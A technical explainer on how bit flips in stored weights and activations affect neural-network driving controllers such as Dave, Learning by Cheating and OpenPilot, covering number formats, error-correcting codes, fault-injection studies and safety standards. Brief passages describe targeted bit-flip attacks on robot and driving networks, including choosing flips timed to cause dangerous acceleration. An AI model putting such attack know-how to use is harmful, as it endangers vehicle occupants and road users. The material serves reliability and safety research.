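# Protecting neural-network driving controllers from corrupted weights and other bit-flip faults

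## Driving networks, stored weights and flipped bits

A driving controller is a neural network whose output directly guides a vehicle. The output may be a steering angle, a few points on the road ahead or a complete planned path. The network computes it from camera images using numbers called weights. Training sets the weights once, and the car's computer then holds them in memory for as long as it drives. An early controller from Nvidia has about 250,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights. Learning by Cheating, a controller that researchers use in simulated towns, has 21 million parameters.

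Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can occasionally turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, in a memory chip or processor. Engineers call this a bit flip. The network can keep producing commands at its usual rate afterward, and these may be unchanged, slightly off or bad enough to drive the car into a wall, depending on which bit flipped, in which number and in which layer.

Engineers can defend against bit flips by adding extra bits to memory that reveal or repair a flip. Software can clip values inside the network that leave their normal range, as the method Ranger does, or keep the weights within a small range. A car can also run the computation twice, or hand control to a backup. Researchers first tried most of these defences on image classifiers, networks that attach a label to a picture. A classifier's error on one picture doesn't affect the next picture, but a steering error moves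 the car, so its camera takes the next picture from the wrong place.

### Three kinds of driving controller

The simplest driving networks output a single number. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes one built at Nvidia, DAVE-2, which later work usually shortens to Dave. Its nine layers take an image from one front-facing camera and output 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. (When the car goes straight, r is infinite and 1/r is zero.) Training pushed the network's command towards the one a human driver had given for the same view. Dave ran at 30 frames per second and steered a test car for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

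Comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance devices, had a similar model. Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, released 7.25 hours of the company's driving data, which includes steering angles and video from a windscreen camera at 20 frames per second. *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (2016) reports that the company's network predicted the steering angle from a single frame of this data with a mean squared error of about 4 square degrees, so it was typically off by about 2 degrees.

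Both models appear in fault studies, in slightly altered form. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020), which introduced Ranger, used a Dave model that outputs the steering angle in radians through an arctangent and a Comma.ai model that outputs it in degrees. This difference affects how far an error turns the wheel. The arctangent is steep near zero, so a change in its input from 0 to 1 moves the angle by 45 degrees, while the same error in a model that works in degrees moves it by 1 degree.

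*Learning by Cheating* (LBC) produces waypoints, positions the car should pass through. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a teacher network that "cheated" by reading the true positions of all roads, cars and pedestrians from the driving simulator CARLA. A second network, the controller, then learned to imitate the teacher without this access. It takes a camera image, the car's speed and a command (follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight). After a shared trunk, the network splits into four branches, one per command, and only the branch for the current command steers the car.

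Each branch draws one heatmap per waypoint, a grid of 96 × 40 cells laid over the camera picture. The waypoint is the average position of the cells, weighted by their heat h:

waypoint = Σ h(x, y) · [x, y] / Σ h(x, y)

The waypoint is an average of positions inside the image, so as long as it is a number, it also falls inside the image, however badly a fault distorts the heatmap. A check for impossible coordinates would therefore not catch the error.

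Ordinary control software then sets the target speed from the spacing of the waypoints and brakes only if that speed falls below 2 km/h. To steer, it fits a circular arc through all the waypoints and aims at a point on the arc. This evens out small errors, but a large error in one waypoint still bends the arc. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) flipped bits in the left-turn branch of LBC. LBC still produced four correct waypoints out of five, but the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

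The third controller, Supercombo, is part of OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which is used on real roads and supports more than 250 car models. OpenPilot requires a human driver to supervise it, which makes it Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, while LBC counts as Level 4 because it has nobody to take over. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes Supercombo and rebuilds its path-planning part. An image network, EfficientNet-B2, processes two consecutive frames and passes its output to a gated recurrent unit, a layer that carries information over from earlier frames. The model then outputs five candidate paths, each with 33 points in three dimensions and a confidence score, and the software follows the path with the highest score. A fault can therefore do harm by raising the score of the wrong path,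 even if it doesn't move any of the paths.

The rebuilt version computes each point's forward distance by applying an exponential function to a raw number, so a small error added to that number becomes a large error in distance. For example, adding 3 makes the point about twenty times as far away.

Supercombo also estimates lane lines, road edges and the position and speed of vehicles ahead, for a total of 6,609 output numbers. Planning software turns these outputs into steering, gas and brake commands. The extra outputs are useful for protection because other software can compare them with the path. LBC outputs only five points, with no other outputs to check them against.

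Comma.ai has since replaced this design. Its 2025 release note *openpilot 0.10* explains that earlier models predicted where a human would drive, and a separate planner worked out how to get there. That release removed the planner for steering, and for speed in one of its two driving modes. By the 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, a small transformer chose the driving actions, the lane lines were used only for display, and the lead-vehicle estimate remained as a fallback. Fault measurements on Supercombo apply to the older network. A flipped bit changes a stored number in the same way in both networks, but those measurements don't show how the resulting error spreads through the newer one.

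### Weights, activations and feature maps

All of these networks mostly multiply numbers by weights and add up the products. In a convolution layer, the weights form small grids called kernels, which are 5 × 5 in Dave's first layers. The computer slides a kernel across the image, multiplies and adds at each position, and writes each sum into a new grid called a feature map. One map might respond to edges that slope to the left, another to road texture. The next layer slides its own kernels across all the maps from the previous layer.

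The kernel keeps the same weights at every position, so a network needs far fewer weights than multiplications. Dave has 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections, so it uses each parameter about 108 times per frame on average.

The network applies an activation function between layers. This is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. An older alternative, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The values a layer passes on are called its activations.

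The weights stay in main memory (DRAM) throughout the drive, and the processor copies them into its caches and registers as needed. At 32 bits each, LBC's 21,268,928 weights fill about 85 megabytes, or 680 million bits that could flip. Supercombo's 5.8 million weights take up 186 million bits. Activations last only until the next frame overwrites them. The arithmetic units produce them and registers and caches hold them, though large feature maps may be stored briefly in main memory before the next layer reads them.

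### What one flip does to a number

Take a weight of 0.05. The usual 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base 2, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits, or mantissa:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(stored exponent − 127)

Since 0.05 is 1.6 × 2^−5, the stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. The first bit represents 128 and is 0. Flipping it raises the exponent to 250, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2^123, or about 1.7 × 10^37. The second bit represents 64 and is already 1, so flipping it lowers the exponent to 58 and shrinks the weight to almost zero.

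The same weight can also be stored as an 8-bit integer. This is called quantization, and it saves memory by storing weights as whole numbers from −128 to 127, together with a scale that converts them back. With a scale of 0.5/127, about 0.0039, the weight 0.05 is 12.7 steps, which rounds to 13, or 00001101 in binary. The leading bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes 13 to −115, which the scale converts to −0.45.

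| Format | Flipped bit | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^37 |
| 32-bit float | second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−21 |
| 32-bit float | sixth exponent bit | 0.8 |
| 32-bit float | sign | −0.05 |
| 32-bit float | top mantissa bit | 0.034 |
| 8-bit integer | sign bit | −0.45 |
| 8-bit integer | next bit down | 0.30 |
| 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 0.047 |

The gap between 10^37 and 0.45 comes from what a bit does in each format. In an integer, each bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, here at most 128 steps, or 0.504. The eight bits can represent only numbers from −0.504 to 0.5. In a floating-point number, flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p) (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026, *RangeGuard*). For the eight exponent bits, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, then about 4 billion, 2 × 10^19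 and 3 × 10^38. A flip in the mantissa, by contrast, changes a number by at most half its size.

The direction of the flip also matters, because changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the number and changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks it. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it always enlarges them. Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, found that every weight in LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, was between about −0.6 and 0.6. They then flipped each of the 32 bits of one weight in turn. Flipping the top exponent bit cut the network's accuracy from 99% to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits, and no other bit had nearly as large an effect. A random flip in a small weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit.

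A bit flip can change a stored 8-bit weight by only a limited amount, but that can still do harm. A weight that goes from 0.05 to −0.45 has changed sign and become nine times as large in magnitude. Networks tolerate quantization because rounding errors are tiny, about 0.001 in this example, and the flip is some 400 times larger. The limit also applies only to the stored weight. Processors usually add up the products of 8-bit numbers in 32-bit integers, where a flip can do more damage. The scale is usually a floating-point number that many weights share, so a flip there can change all of them.

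Number format is one reason to be careful when comparing studies. Schmedding and colleagues flipped bits in 32-bit floating-point weights. The Ranger experiments of Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, in which each bit adds a fixed amount, as in the 8-bit weight above, but the amounts are far bigger. Their 16-bit version had 14 bits for the whole-number part, so flipping a high bit changed a value by thousands. This is a serious error, but far smaller than the 10^37 that a flip can produce in a 32-bit floating-point weight.

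A flipped bit can also turn a floating-point weight into infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of a meaningless calculation). The format reserves the stored exponent 255 for these two values. A weight of exactly 1 has exponent 127, and flipping the exponent's top bit gives 255, which makes the weight infinity. The same flip turns a weight of 1.5 into NaN. A smaller weight stays finite after the flip but can overflow when multiplied. The format's largest number is about 3.4 × 10^38, so our corrupted weight of 1.7 × 10^37 becomes infinity when multiplied by an activation above 20. Infinity times zero is NaN, and ReLU outputs many zeros. Any sum that contains a NaN is also NaN, so the damage spreads. A check that only tests whether a value is greater than a limit can miss a NaN, because the comparison returns false.

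### One frame or every frame

A weight fault is a flipped bit in a stored weight, and it lasts until something rewrites the weight. An activation fault is a flipped bit in a value that the network computes during one run. The two faults can flip the same bit position in the same number format and still affect the car very differently.

In the last layer of an LBC branch, a single weight connects one feature map to the heatmap of one waypoint, and the network uses that weight at all 3,840 cells of the heatmap. If the weight flips, every cell whose input isn't zero is wrong on every frame for as long as the car follows that branch's command. A fault in the left-turn branch therefore has no effect if the car never turns left. A flipped weight in an earlier layer matters whatever the command. It corrupts a whole feature map, and every kernel in the next layer takes that map as input.

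The damage can be smaller if the weight is negative. If a weight of −0.05 becomes −1.7 × 10^37, multiplying it by positive activations produces enormous negative sums, which a ReLU directly afterwards sets to zero. The network then loses one feature map but may well keep working. If the weight is positive, the sums are enormous and positive, and the ReLU passes them on unchanged.

An activation fault starts in one cell of one map, but a 3 × 3 convolution spreads it to as many as nine cells in every map of the next layer, and a second convolution spreads it to as many as 25. Chen and colleagues give the example of a flip that raises a value from 2 to 1,026 just before a convolution. Every kernel uses that value, so every kernel's output is wrong. The fault does not carry over to the next frame, which starts from a new image. At Dave's 30 frames per second, it therefore spoils one command,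 which lasts 33 milliseconds. A weight fault persists across frames, so it can spoil any of the 1,800 commands computed each minute.

Supercombo's recurrent layer passes a set of numbers from each frame to the next, so an activation fault that reaches those numbers can affect later frames. Dave and LBC process each frame independently, so their activation faults do not carry over.

### Silent data corruption and error-correcting codes

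A bit flip that crashes the program is at least noticeable. Silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong output with no error signal, is worse. A classifier's output counts as wrong if the fault changes the label, but a steering angle almost never stays exactly the same after a fault, so researchers have to choose how large a deviation counts as an SDC. Chen and colleagues used four thresholds, 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees from the correct angle, and the same set of flips gives a different SDC rate at each. In one of their runs, a single fault changed the angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, which exceeds all four thresholds. The 15-degree threshold is more debatable because their Comma.ai model had a root-mean-square error of about 24 degrees without any fault, so some of the SDCs at that threshold are smaller than the model's ordinary errors.

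Schmedding and colleagues let the faulty network drive a simulated car instead of setting a threshold on its output. They counted crashes and hazards, which are dangerous states such as leaving the lane. A network can have a low silent data corruption (SDC) rate and a high hazard rate, or the reverse.

The standard defence in memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), most commonly SECDED, short for "single error correction, double error detection". A typical version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the groups overlap so that each single flip causes a different combination of checks to fail. When the memory controller reads the word, it uses that combination to identify the flipped bit and flip it back. Two flips produce a combination that matches no single flip, so the controller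 can report the error but can't repair the word. Three flips can produce the same combination as a single flip, and the controller may then change a bit that was correct and report the word as repaired.

Which faults are worth studying depends on how far one trusts this code, and the two driving studies differ on that. Chen and colleagues assume that ECC or a simpler parity check protects main memory, caches and registers. They therefore study flips in the processor's arithmetic, which are activation faults, and Ranger's published results are about those. Schmedding and colleagues put two flips into the same stored weight in most of their experiments, because SECDED can detect two flips but can't repair them. Their corrupted controllers keep driving anyway, so the results describe a car whose software ignores the detected error or whose memory has no such code. They also tried three flips,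 which they treat as undetectable.

Faults that defeat the memory's error-correcting code do occur, at least in data centres. Ko and colleagues report that practical failures in the stacked memory of data-centre GPUs can corrupt up to 4 bytes in a 32-byte block that has only 2 bytes of check data.

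## Deciding which faults the controller must survive

An engineer has to decide which faults a driving controller must survive before choosing how to protect it, because a defence against one kind of fault may do little against another. Clipping activations to their normal range removes enormous values but not wrong values within that range. ECC repairs a flipped weight but does not correct a wrong product from a multiplier.

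### What SECDED does with each fault

| Fault | How long it lasts | What SECDED does |
|---|---|---|
| One flip in the processor's arithmetic | One run of the network | Nothing |
| One flip in a memory word | Until something rewrites the word | Repairs it |
| Two flips in one word | Until something rewrites the word | Reports them but can't repair them |
| Three flips in one word | Until something rewrites the word | May miss them, or "repair" a correct bit |
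| Dense error, up to 32 bits at once | Until rewritten, or for good if the chip is defective | No guarantee |
| Permanent defect in the processor | Until someone replaces the part | Nothing |
| Deliberate flips in memory | Until something rewrites the words | The same as for accidental flips |

In their work on Ranger, Chen and colleagues assume at most one arithmetic fault per run, located in the arithmetic units or in the pipeline registers, which hold values between the steps of a calculation. SECDED can't catch such a fault because it only checks whether a number has changed since it was stored. If the processor computes 1,026 instead of 2, the memory controller generates check bits for 1,026, and every later read passes the check.

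For stored weights, the number of flips per memory word matters because SECDED can correct only one flip in each word. A 64-bit word holds two 32-bit weights or eight 8-bit ones, so SECDED can't repair two flips in the same word even when they hit different weights. Two random flips in a 64-bit word hit different 32-bit weights about half the time, and the single-weight experiments of Schmedding and colleagues don't cover that case.

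Software in a data centre can respond to a reported double flip by stopping the job and restarting it, but a car on a motorway needs a clean copy of the corrupted weight or something else to take over the driving.

A single bit flip can do more harm than two or three. Schmedding and colleagues compared four kinds of fault in LBC, using the 500 weights they had ranked as most important. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the mantissa. One would expect this order if the double and triple flips were at random positions, because a random pair includes at least one of the eight exponent bits 44% of the time, and a random triple 59% of the time. SECDED always repairs single flips, including the most harmful of these four faults, so these results make ECC look more useful than a simple count of flips would suggest.

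Two unrelated flips will almost never land in the same 64-bit word. LBC's weights fill about 680 million bits, so after one flip, a second random flip has about a 1 in 11 million chance of hitting the same word. Double and triple flips matter mainly because a single physical cause can damage several neighbouring bits.

Ko and colleagues describe such a cause in HBM, the stacked memory used in data-centre GPUs. One small circuit, a sub-wordline driver, typically serves 32 data bits per access. If it fails, all 32 can be wrong, enough to corrupt a whole 32-bit weight or four 8-bit weights. HBM3, the third generation, has an internal error-correcting code, but it corrects at most 16 bits, so the error reaches the GPU.

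### How often memory errors occur

Engineers count hardware failures in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For SRAM, the fast memory used in caches, *Random hardware faults* (2014) gives 1,000 FIT per megabit as a reasonable estimate from older sources. At that rate, 4 megabytes of SRAM without ECC would have a bit flip about every 31,000 hours, and a fleet of 31,000 cars driving at once, each with that much SRAM, would have about one every hour.

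Error rates in main memory vary far more. Ko and colleagues compare two large field studies. ByteDance saw an average of 0.07 errors per device per month in the DDR4 memory of 100,000 servers. Huawei saw 35 per device per month in the HBM2 memory of 15,000 accelerators, about 500 times as many. Some of that gap may come from how errors are counted. One permanent defect produces a new error each time the processor reads the bad spot, and HBM is read more often.

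Newer stacked memory does better. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours for the cluster and once per 295,000 GPU-hours. The hardware detected these errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes another 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, a figure that includes only the cases someone eventually found.

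These figures come from data centres, not cars. A car's memory is exposed to different temperatures and vibration and may be of a different type, so the figures show which error patterns are physically possible but not how often they will occur in a driving computer.

### Defects in the processor

Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU by forcing individual wires to stay at 0 or 1 in a gate-level model cut down to two compute blocks. The model ran 63 small test programs, mostly additions, multiplications and matrix products. Its caches and memory had ECC, but about 25,000 runs still ended in silent data corruption, with some 600 million wrong values in total.

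About 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were nonzero finite numbers, and 1% were infinity or NaN. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the errors in the nonzero finite group, whereas an earlier study of Alibaba's CPUs found a share of 72% to 98%. Exponent bits flipped less often than mantissa bits.

Range restriction would miss many of these errors. A clamp leaves a wrong zero alone because zero is a normal output of ReLU, and a number with a wrong mantissa will often stay in range. A check for NaN or infinity would catch about one wrong value in a hundred.

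The results also cast doubt on one of the Ranger assumptions. Chen and colleagues left out faults in the processor's control logic, which schedules the calculations, because it takes up little of the chip. In the GPU model, defects in this logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a compute block's output. Chen and colleagues also tested Ranger with several bit flips at once, but these are a much smaller disturbance than losing half a feature map.

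The high share of zeros may partly reflect the test set-up. The output memory initially held zeros, so a zero remained whenever a defect blocked a write. A driving controller reuses its memory from frame to frame, so a missing write could instead leave an activation from an earlier image, a wrong value that would be just as hard to spot by its size. The study also covers only permanent defects, so it doesn't show that a temporary fault from a particle strike would produce the same mix of errors.

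Permanent defects also affect storage. eeNews Europe's *Flash memory failure leads to Tesla recall* describes a recall of 158,000 Model S and Model X cars after flash memory chip failures disabled the rear-view camera and other functions. As far as the article reports, those chips held no driving network, but a controller that reloads damaged weights from a clean copy depends on the storage that holds that copy.

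### Deliberate flips

Bit flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random ones. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Three selected flips in one network's 8-bit weights cut its success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 88% to zero, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. Networks with a different kind of output stage needed about 100 to 300 selected flips.

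Gao and colleagues changed the weights in software and assumed memory without effective ECC. Other researchers have physically flipped bits in GPU memory, though none of these studies attacked a car. Still, a controller that survives thousands of random flips may fail after a few selected ones, and field error rates can't be used to estimate how often attacks will occur.

### Bit flips in real crashes

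Schmedding and colleagues write that transient faults have already contributed to vehicle crashes. Their only source is a 2013 news article about Toyota, and the case behind it is disputed.

The case concerns a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, killing one person. The car's electronic throttle was run by conventional software, not a neural network. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle system, and Toyota blamed the driver. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

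Michael Barr, a software engineer who examined Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, explained to the jury how a bit flip could cause such a crash. The throttle computer ran 24 tasks, one of which read the accelerator pedal and set the throttle. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* showed that one flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task for good. In a vehicle test with the throttle task stopped, the car accelerated from its cruise setting of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no safety function activated for 30 seconds.

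Barr also found software bugs that could stop a task by corrupting the same memory, and restarting the car erases the evidence. He thought it more likely than not that the task had stopped, but he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty.

NASA's earlier *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) instead found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings that drivers reported, but added that this "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) describes the same study less cautiously, quoting the transportation secretary's statement that there is "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

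Part of the disagreement is about ECC. The NASA team believed that the throttle computer's memory had SECDED, but Barr found that it had none. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified for the plaintiffs, agrees with Barr in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) and thinks NASA relied on what Toyota had told it. Toyota told WSB-TV that the plaintiffs' experts had produced no evidence of a real-world scenario in which its electronics could cause high-speed unintended acceleration.

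So there is no evidence that a bit flipped in that car, although there is good evidence that a flip could have stopped the throttle task. The case is weak support for the claim that bit flips have caused crashes, and it doesn't show how a neural network responds to a bit flip.

### Failure-rate targets

Chen and colleagues take their safety requirement from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. They describe it as a limit of 10 FIT, or one failure per 100 million hours. This is the usual target for ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four safety levels, so it doesn't apply to every electronic part in a car.

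The hardware part of the standard, ISO (2018), limits random failures that violate a safety goal, such as the goal that the car must not steer out of its lane. A bit flip that leaves the car on course doesn't count toward this limit. Engineers have to divide the allowance among all the hardware that could violate the same goal, so the network can use only part of it.

Fault-injection studies measure how often a fault does harm once it has happened, so getting a FIT figure still requires multiplying by how often faults happen. If a processor has 1,000 FIT of arithmetic faults and one in ten makes the car steer dangerously, the dangerous faults come to 100 FIT, ten times the target. A defence that stops 90% of them would reduce this to 10 FIT, which uses the whole target and leaves no allowance for the sensors, the steering motor or the rest of the computer.

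Koopman made a similar estimate for conventional car electronics. He assumed that each chip has one hardware fault per 100,000 hours and that perhaps 2% of these faults are dangerous. That gives 200 FIT, or 31 dangerous faults a year across one model year of the Camry, about 430,000 cars driven an hour a day. The 2% is a rough guess, but even if it were ten times too high, the rate of dangerous faults would still be twice the ASIL D target.

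The standard is being revised. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the new hardware part on 14 October 2026, and the 2018 edition is still the published one. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would come out in 2027.

ISO 26262 doesn't cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken. This leaves a large gap for neural networks, since a controller can steer badly even when none of its bits are corrupted. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components (ISO, 2024). A bit flip in a weight counts as a random hardware error.

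### The time budget

A defence must also be fast enough for the car to process each image on time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the car has to process an image every 33 milliseconds. The network, YOLOv5, detects objects but doesn't steer, and takes 25.5 milliseconds per image. This leaves 7.5 milliseconds for protection, which is 29% of the network's running time or 23% of the time available per image.

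The real budget is less than 7.5 milliseconds, because running times vary from frame to frame and the car needs a safety margin. Even the full 7.5 milliseconds would be too short for the simplest defence, which is to run the network twice on the same processor and compare the answers. Two runs take 51 milliseconds, so the command would arrive 18 milliseconds late. Repeating the calculation only after detecting an error would also make the command late, but only on the frames where an error occurs. A second processor would avoid the delay, but the car maker would have to pay for it.

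These limits depend heavily on the frame rate. At 20 frames per second, the rate of Comma.ai's early driving videos, each frame lasts 50 milliseconds. The same network would then finish with 24.5 milliseconds left, and a second run would finish 1 millisecond late.

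## Measuring how the unprotected controller fails

Before testing a protection, an engineer needs to measure how the unprotected controller drives with and without faults, because it makes some mistakes even without them. In tests by Schmedding and colleagues, OpenPilot crossed a lane line in 10% of fault-free drives and 23.4% of drives with random faults, so the faults accounted for only about 13 percentage points of the higher rate.

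Engineers get the second measurement through fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose and observing the effect. Schmedding and colleagues changed one weight in the network's file, loaded the file and let the network drive a car in CARLA. They kept the map, starting positions, destination, weather and random seed the same for every fault, so most of the difference between two runs came from the fault.

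A hazard occurred when the car followed the vehicle ahead too closely while still gaining on it, or when it left its lane by more than a set distance, such as 0.1 metres, while travelling above a set speed. Touching a lane line didn't count. An accident was a collision with the vehicle ahead, a roadside object or a car in the next lane, and it ended the run.

### Too many faults to test

Each of the 186 million bits in Supercombo's weights, and of the 680 million in LBC's, is a possible fault site. At one minute per simulated drive, testing them all would take about 350 years for Supercombo and 1,300 years for LBC. If two bits flip in the same weight, there are 2.9 billion possible pairs in Supercombo and 10.5 billion in LBC. (Schmedding and colleagues list twice as many because they count each pair in both orders.)

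Engineers therefore test a random sample. The usual formula for its size comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*:

n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the assumed share of faults that do harm. Setting p to 0.5 is the most cautious choice because it gives the largest sample. With e set to 3 percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 1,067 faults for either network, since N hardly matters once it is in the millions. Schmedding and colleagues rounded this to 1,000.

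Such a sample gives a good estimate of the share of faults that cause a hazard, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose one double flip in 10,000 makes the car swerve into oncoming traffic. LBC would have about a million such faults, and a random sample of 1,000 would still have a 90% chance of containing none of them. Even if none of the 1,000 causes a swerve, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

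A small sample also gives little information about where a network is weak. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues checked this on two image classifiers by testing every possible fault in which a weight bit is stuck at 0 or 1. Testing all 17 million such faults in the smaller network, ResNet-20, took 37 days. A random sample of 16,625 faults was large enough to estimate the failure rate of the whole network, but only 27 of them were in the first layer, too few to estimate that layer's failure rate.

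Newer methods need fewer tests to estimate failure rates in detail. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups weights whose values change by a similar amount when a given bit flips, then tests more faults in the groups that are common or hard to predict. For six layers of a small image classifier, it needed 48,465 faults to estimate the failure rate of each bit position in each layer to within 1 percentage point, compared with 310,446 for an earlier method. At a minute per drive, testing 48,465 faults would take 34 days on one computer, or less if several shared the work. But a margin of 1 percentage point is still too wide to reveal a one-in-10,000 fault.

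In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected 5,000 random faults into two industrial driving systems, from Nvidia and Baidu. This took several weeks and caused no hazards. They then used a statistical model of the car to predict which faults would leave it too little room to stop. In under four hours, they used the model to select 561 faults from a list of 98,400, and 460 of these caused hazards. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 driving scenes.

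Jha and colleagues' result doesn't apply directly to weight faults. They assumed that ECC protected the memory, and they studied brief faults in systems that recompute their commands 60 to 100 times a second. The next computation usually replaced a wrong command before the car had reacted much, but a corrupted weight would make the next command wrong too.

### Ranking weights by importance

To find more of the dangerous faults, Schmedding and colleagues also ranked the weights and tested the highest-ranked ones. They gave each weight a score:

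importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient is the rate at which the network's error changes when the weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero, and squaring the product removes its sign. For example, a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.0025.

Engineers developed this score for pruning, or deleting weights a network can do without. It works well for a flip that shrinks a weight to almost nothing, but not for one that makes it enormous, because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes. A weight close to zero usually gets a very low score, even though flipping its top exponent bit can make it huge. The highest-ranked weights are therefore ones the network relies on, but not always the ones where a flip does the most damage.

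Schmedding and colleagues computed the scores from recordings of real driving. Both networks had high-scoring weights throughout, but the highest scores were mostly in the early layers.

### Double flips in LBC and OpenPilot

The main experiment flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight. The car drove on a curved road in cloudy weather, with the fault present from the start.

| Controller | Weight with the fault | Crossed a lane line | Hazard | Accident |
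|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LBC | Random | 6% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| LBC | Top 500 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| LBC | Top 50 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenPilot | None | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot | Random | 23.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| OpenPilot | Top 500 | 29.6% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| OpenPilot | Top 50 | 62.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% |

The LBC runs had no vehicle ahead, so the only possible hazard was leaving the lane. Every hazard in these runs became an accident. Hazards typically began within one or two seconds, and LBC has no safety checks that could stop the car.

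OpenPilot had many hazards but few accidents, largely because it handed control back to the driver in about a fifth of the faulty runs. Its hazards also took longer to develop. With faults in the top-ranked weights, they appeared only after 15 seconds and became more frequent towards 50 seconds.

Corrupting the top-ranked weights instead of random ones made hazards about nine times as common in OpenPilot and a little over twice as common in LBC. In OpenPilot, most of the increase came from leaving the lane, which rose from 0.6% of runs with random weights to 16.3% with the top 50. Following too closely rose from 2% to 7.9%.

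Only the failure rates for random weights can be used to estimate how often a car would fail on the road, because cosmic rays hit weights regardless of their importance. For LBC, 5.9% of double flips in random weights caused a failure, with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. The rates for top-ranked weights help an engineer decide which weights to protect first.

Schmedding and colleagues also drove four corrupted versions of LBC repeatedly. Faults in layers 10, 30 and 37 caused an accident on every drive, and a fault in layer 38 did so on 84.7% of drives. They attribute the difference to errors from earlier faults spreading through many more layers before reaching the waypoints. Four faults are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a single fault can make a crash certain on a given route.

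### Which bits cause the hazards

Schmedding and colleagues compared four kinds of bit flip in LBC, in both cloudy and rainy weather. The most harmful were also the most likely to hit the exponent's top bit, assuming the flip positions are random.

| Flips in one weight | Chance of hitting the exponent | Chance of hitting its top bit | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the exponent | 100% | 12.5% | Most |
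| Three, anywhere | 59% | 9.4% | Second |
| Two, anywhere | 44% | 6.3% | Third |
| One, in the mantissa | 0% | 0% | Fewest |

Double flips in random weights caused hazards in LBC 5.9% of the time, which is also close to the 6.3% chance that a double flip hits the top exponent bit. Flipping this one bit may cause nearly all the hazards from ordinary weights. Schmedding and colleagues don't break down the hazards by bit, so the match could be a coincidence. In the top 500 weights, double flips caused hazards 12% of the time, so other bits must also be dangerous there.

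This matters for protection. If most of the danger comes from enormous weights, a simple limit on size would remove most of it.

### Choosing faults by their effect on the path

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, looked for more dangerous faults in OpenPilot with a method called STAFI. It takes the 100 weights with the highest importance scores and picks the two bits within them whose flips push the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction on recorded driving. It then flips those bits only when the driving situation is risky. For example, it flips bits that make the car accelerate when the car is already close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it.

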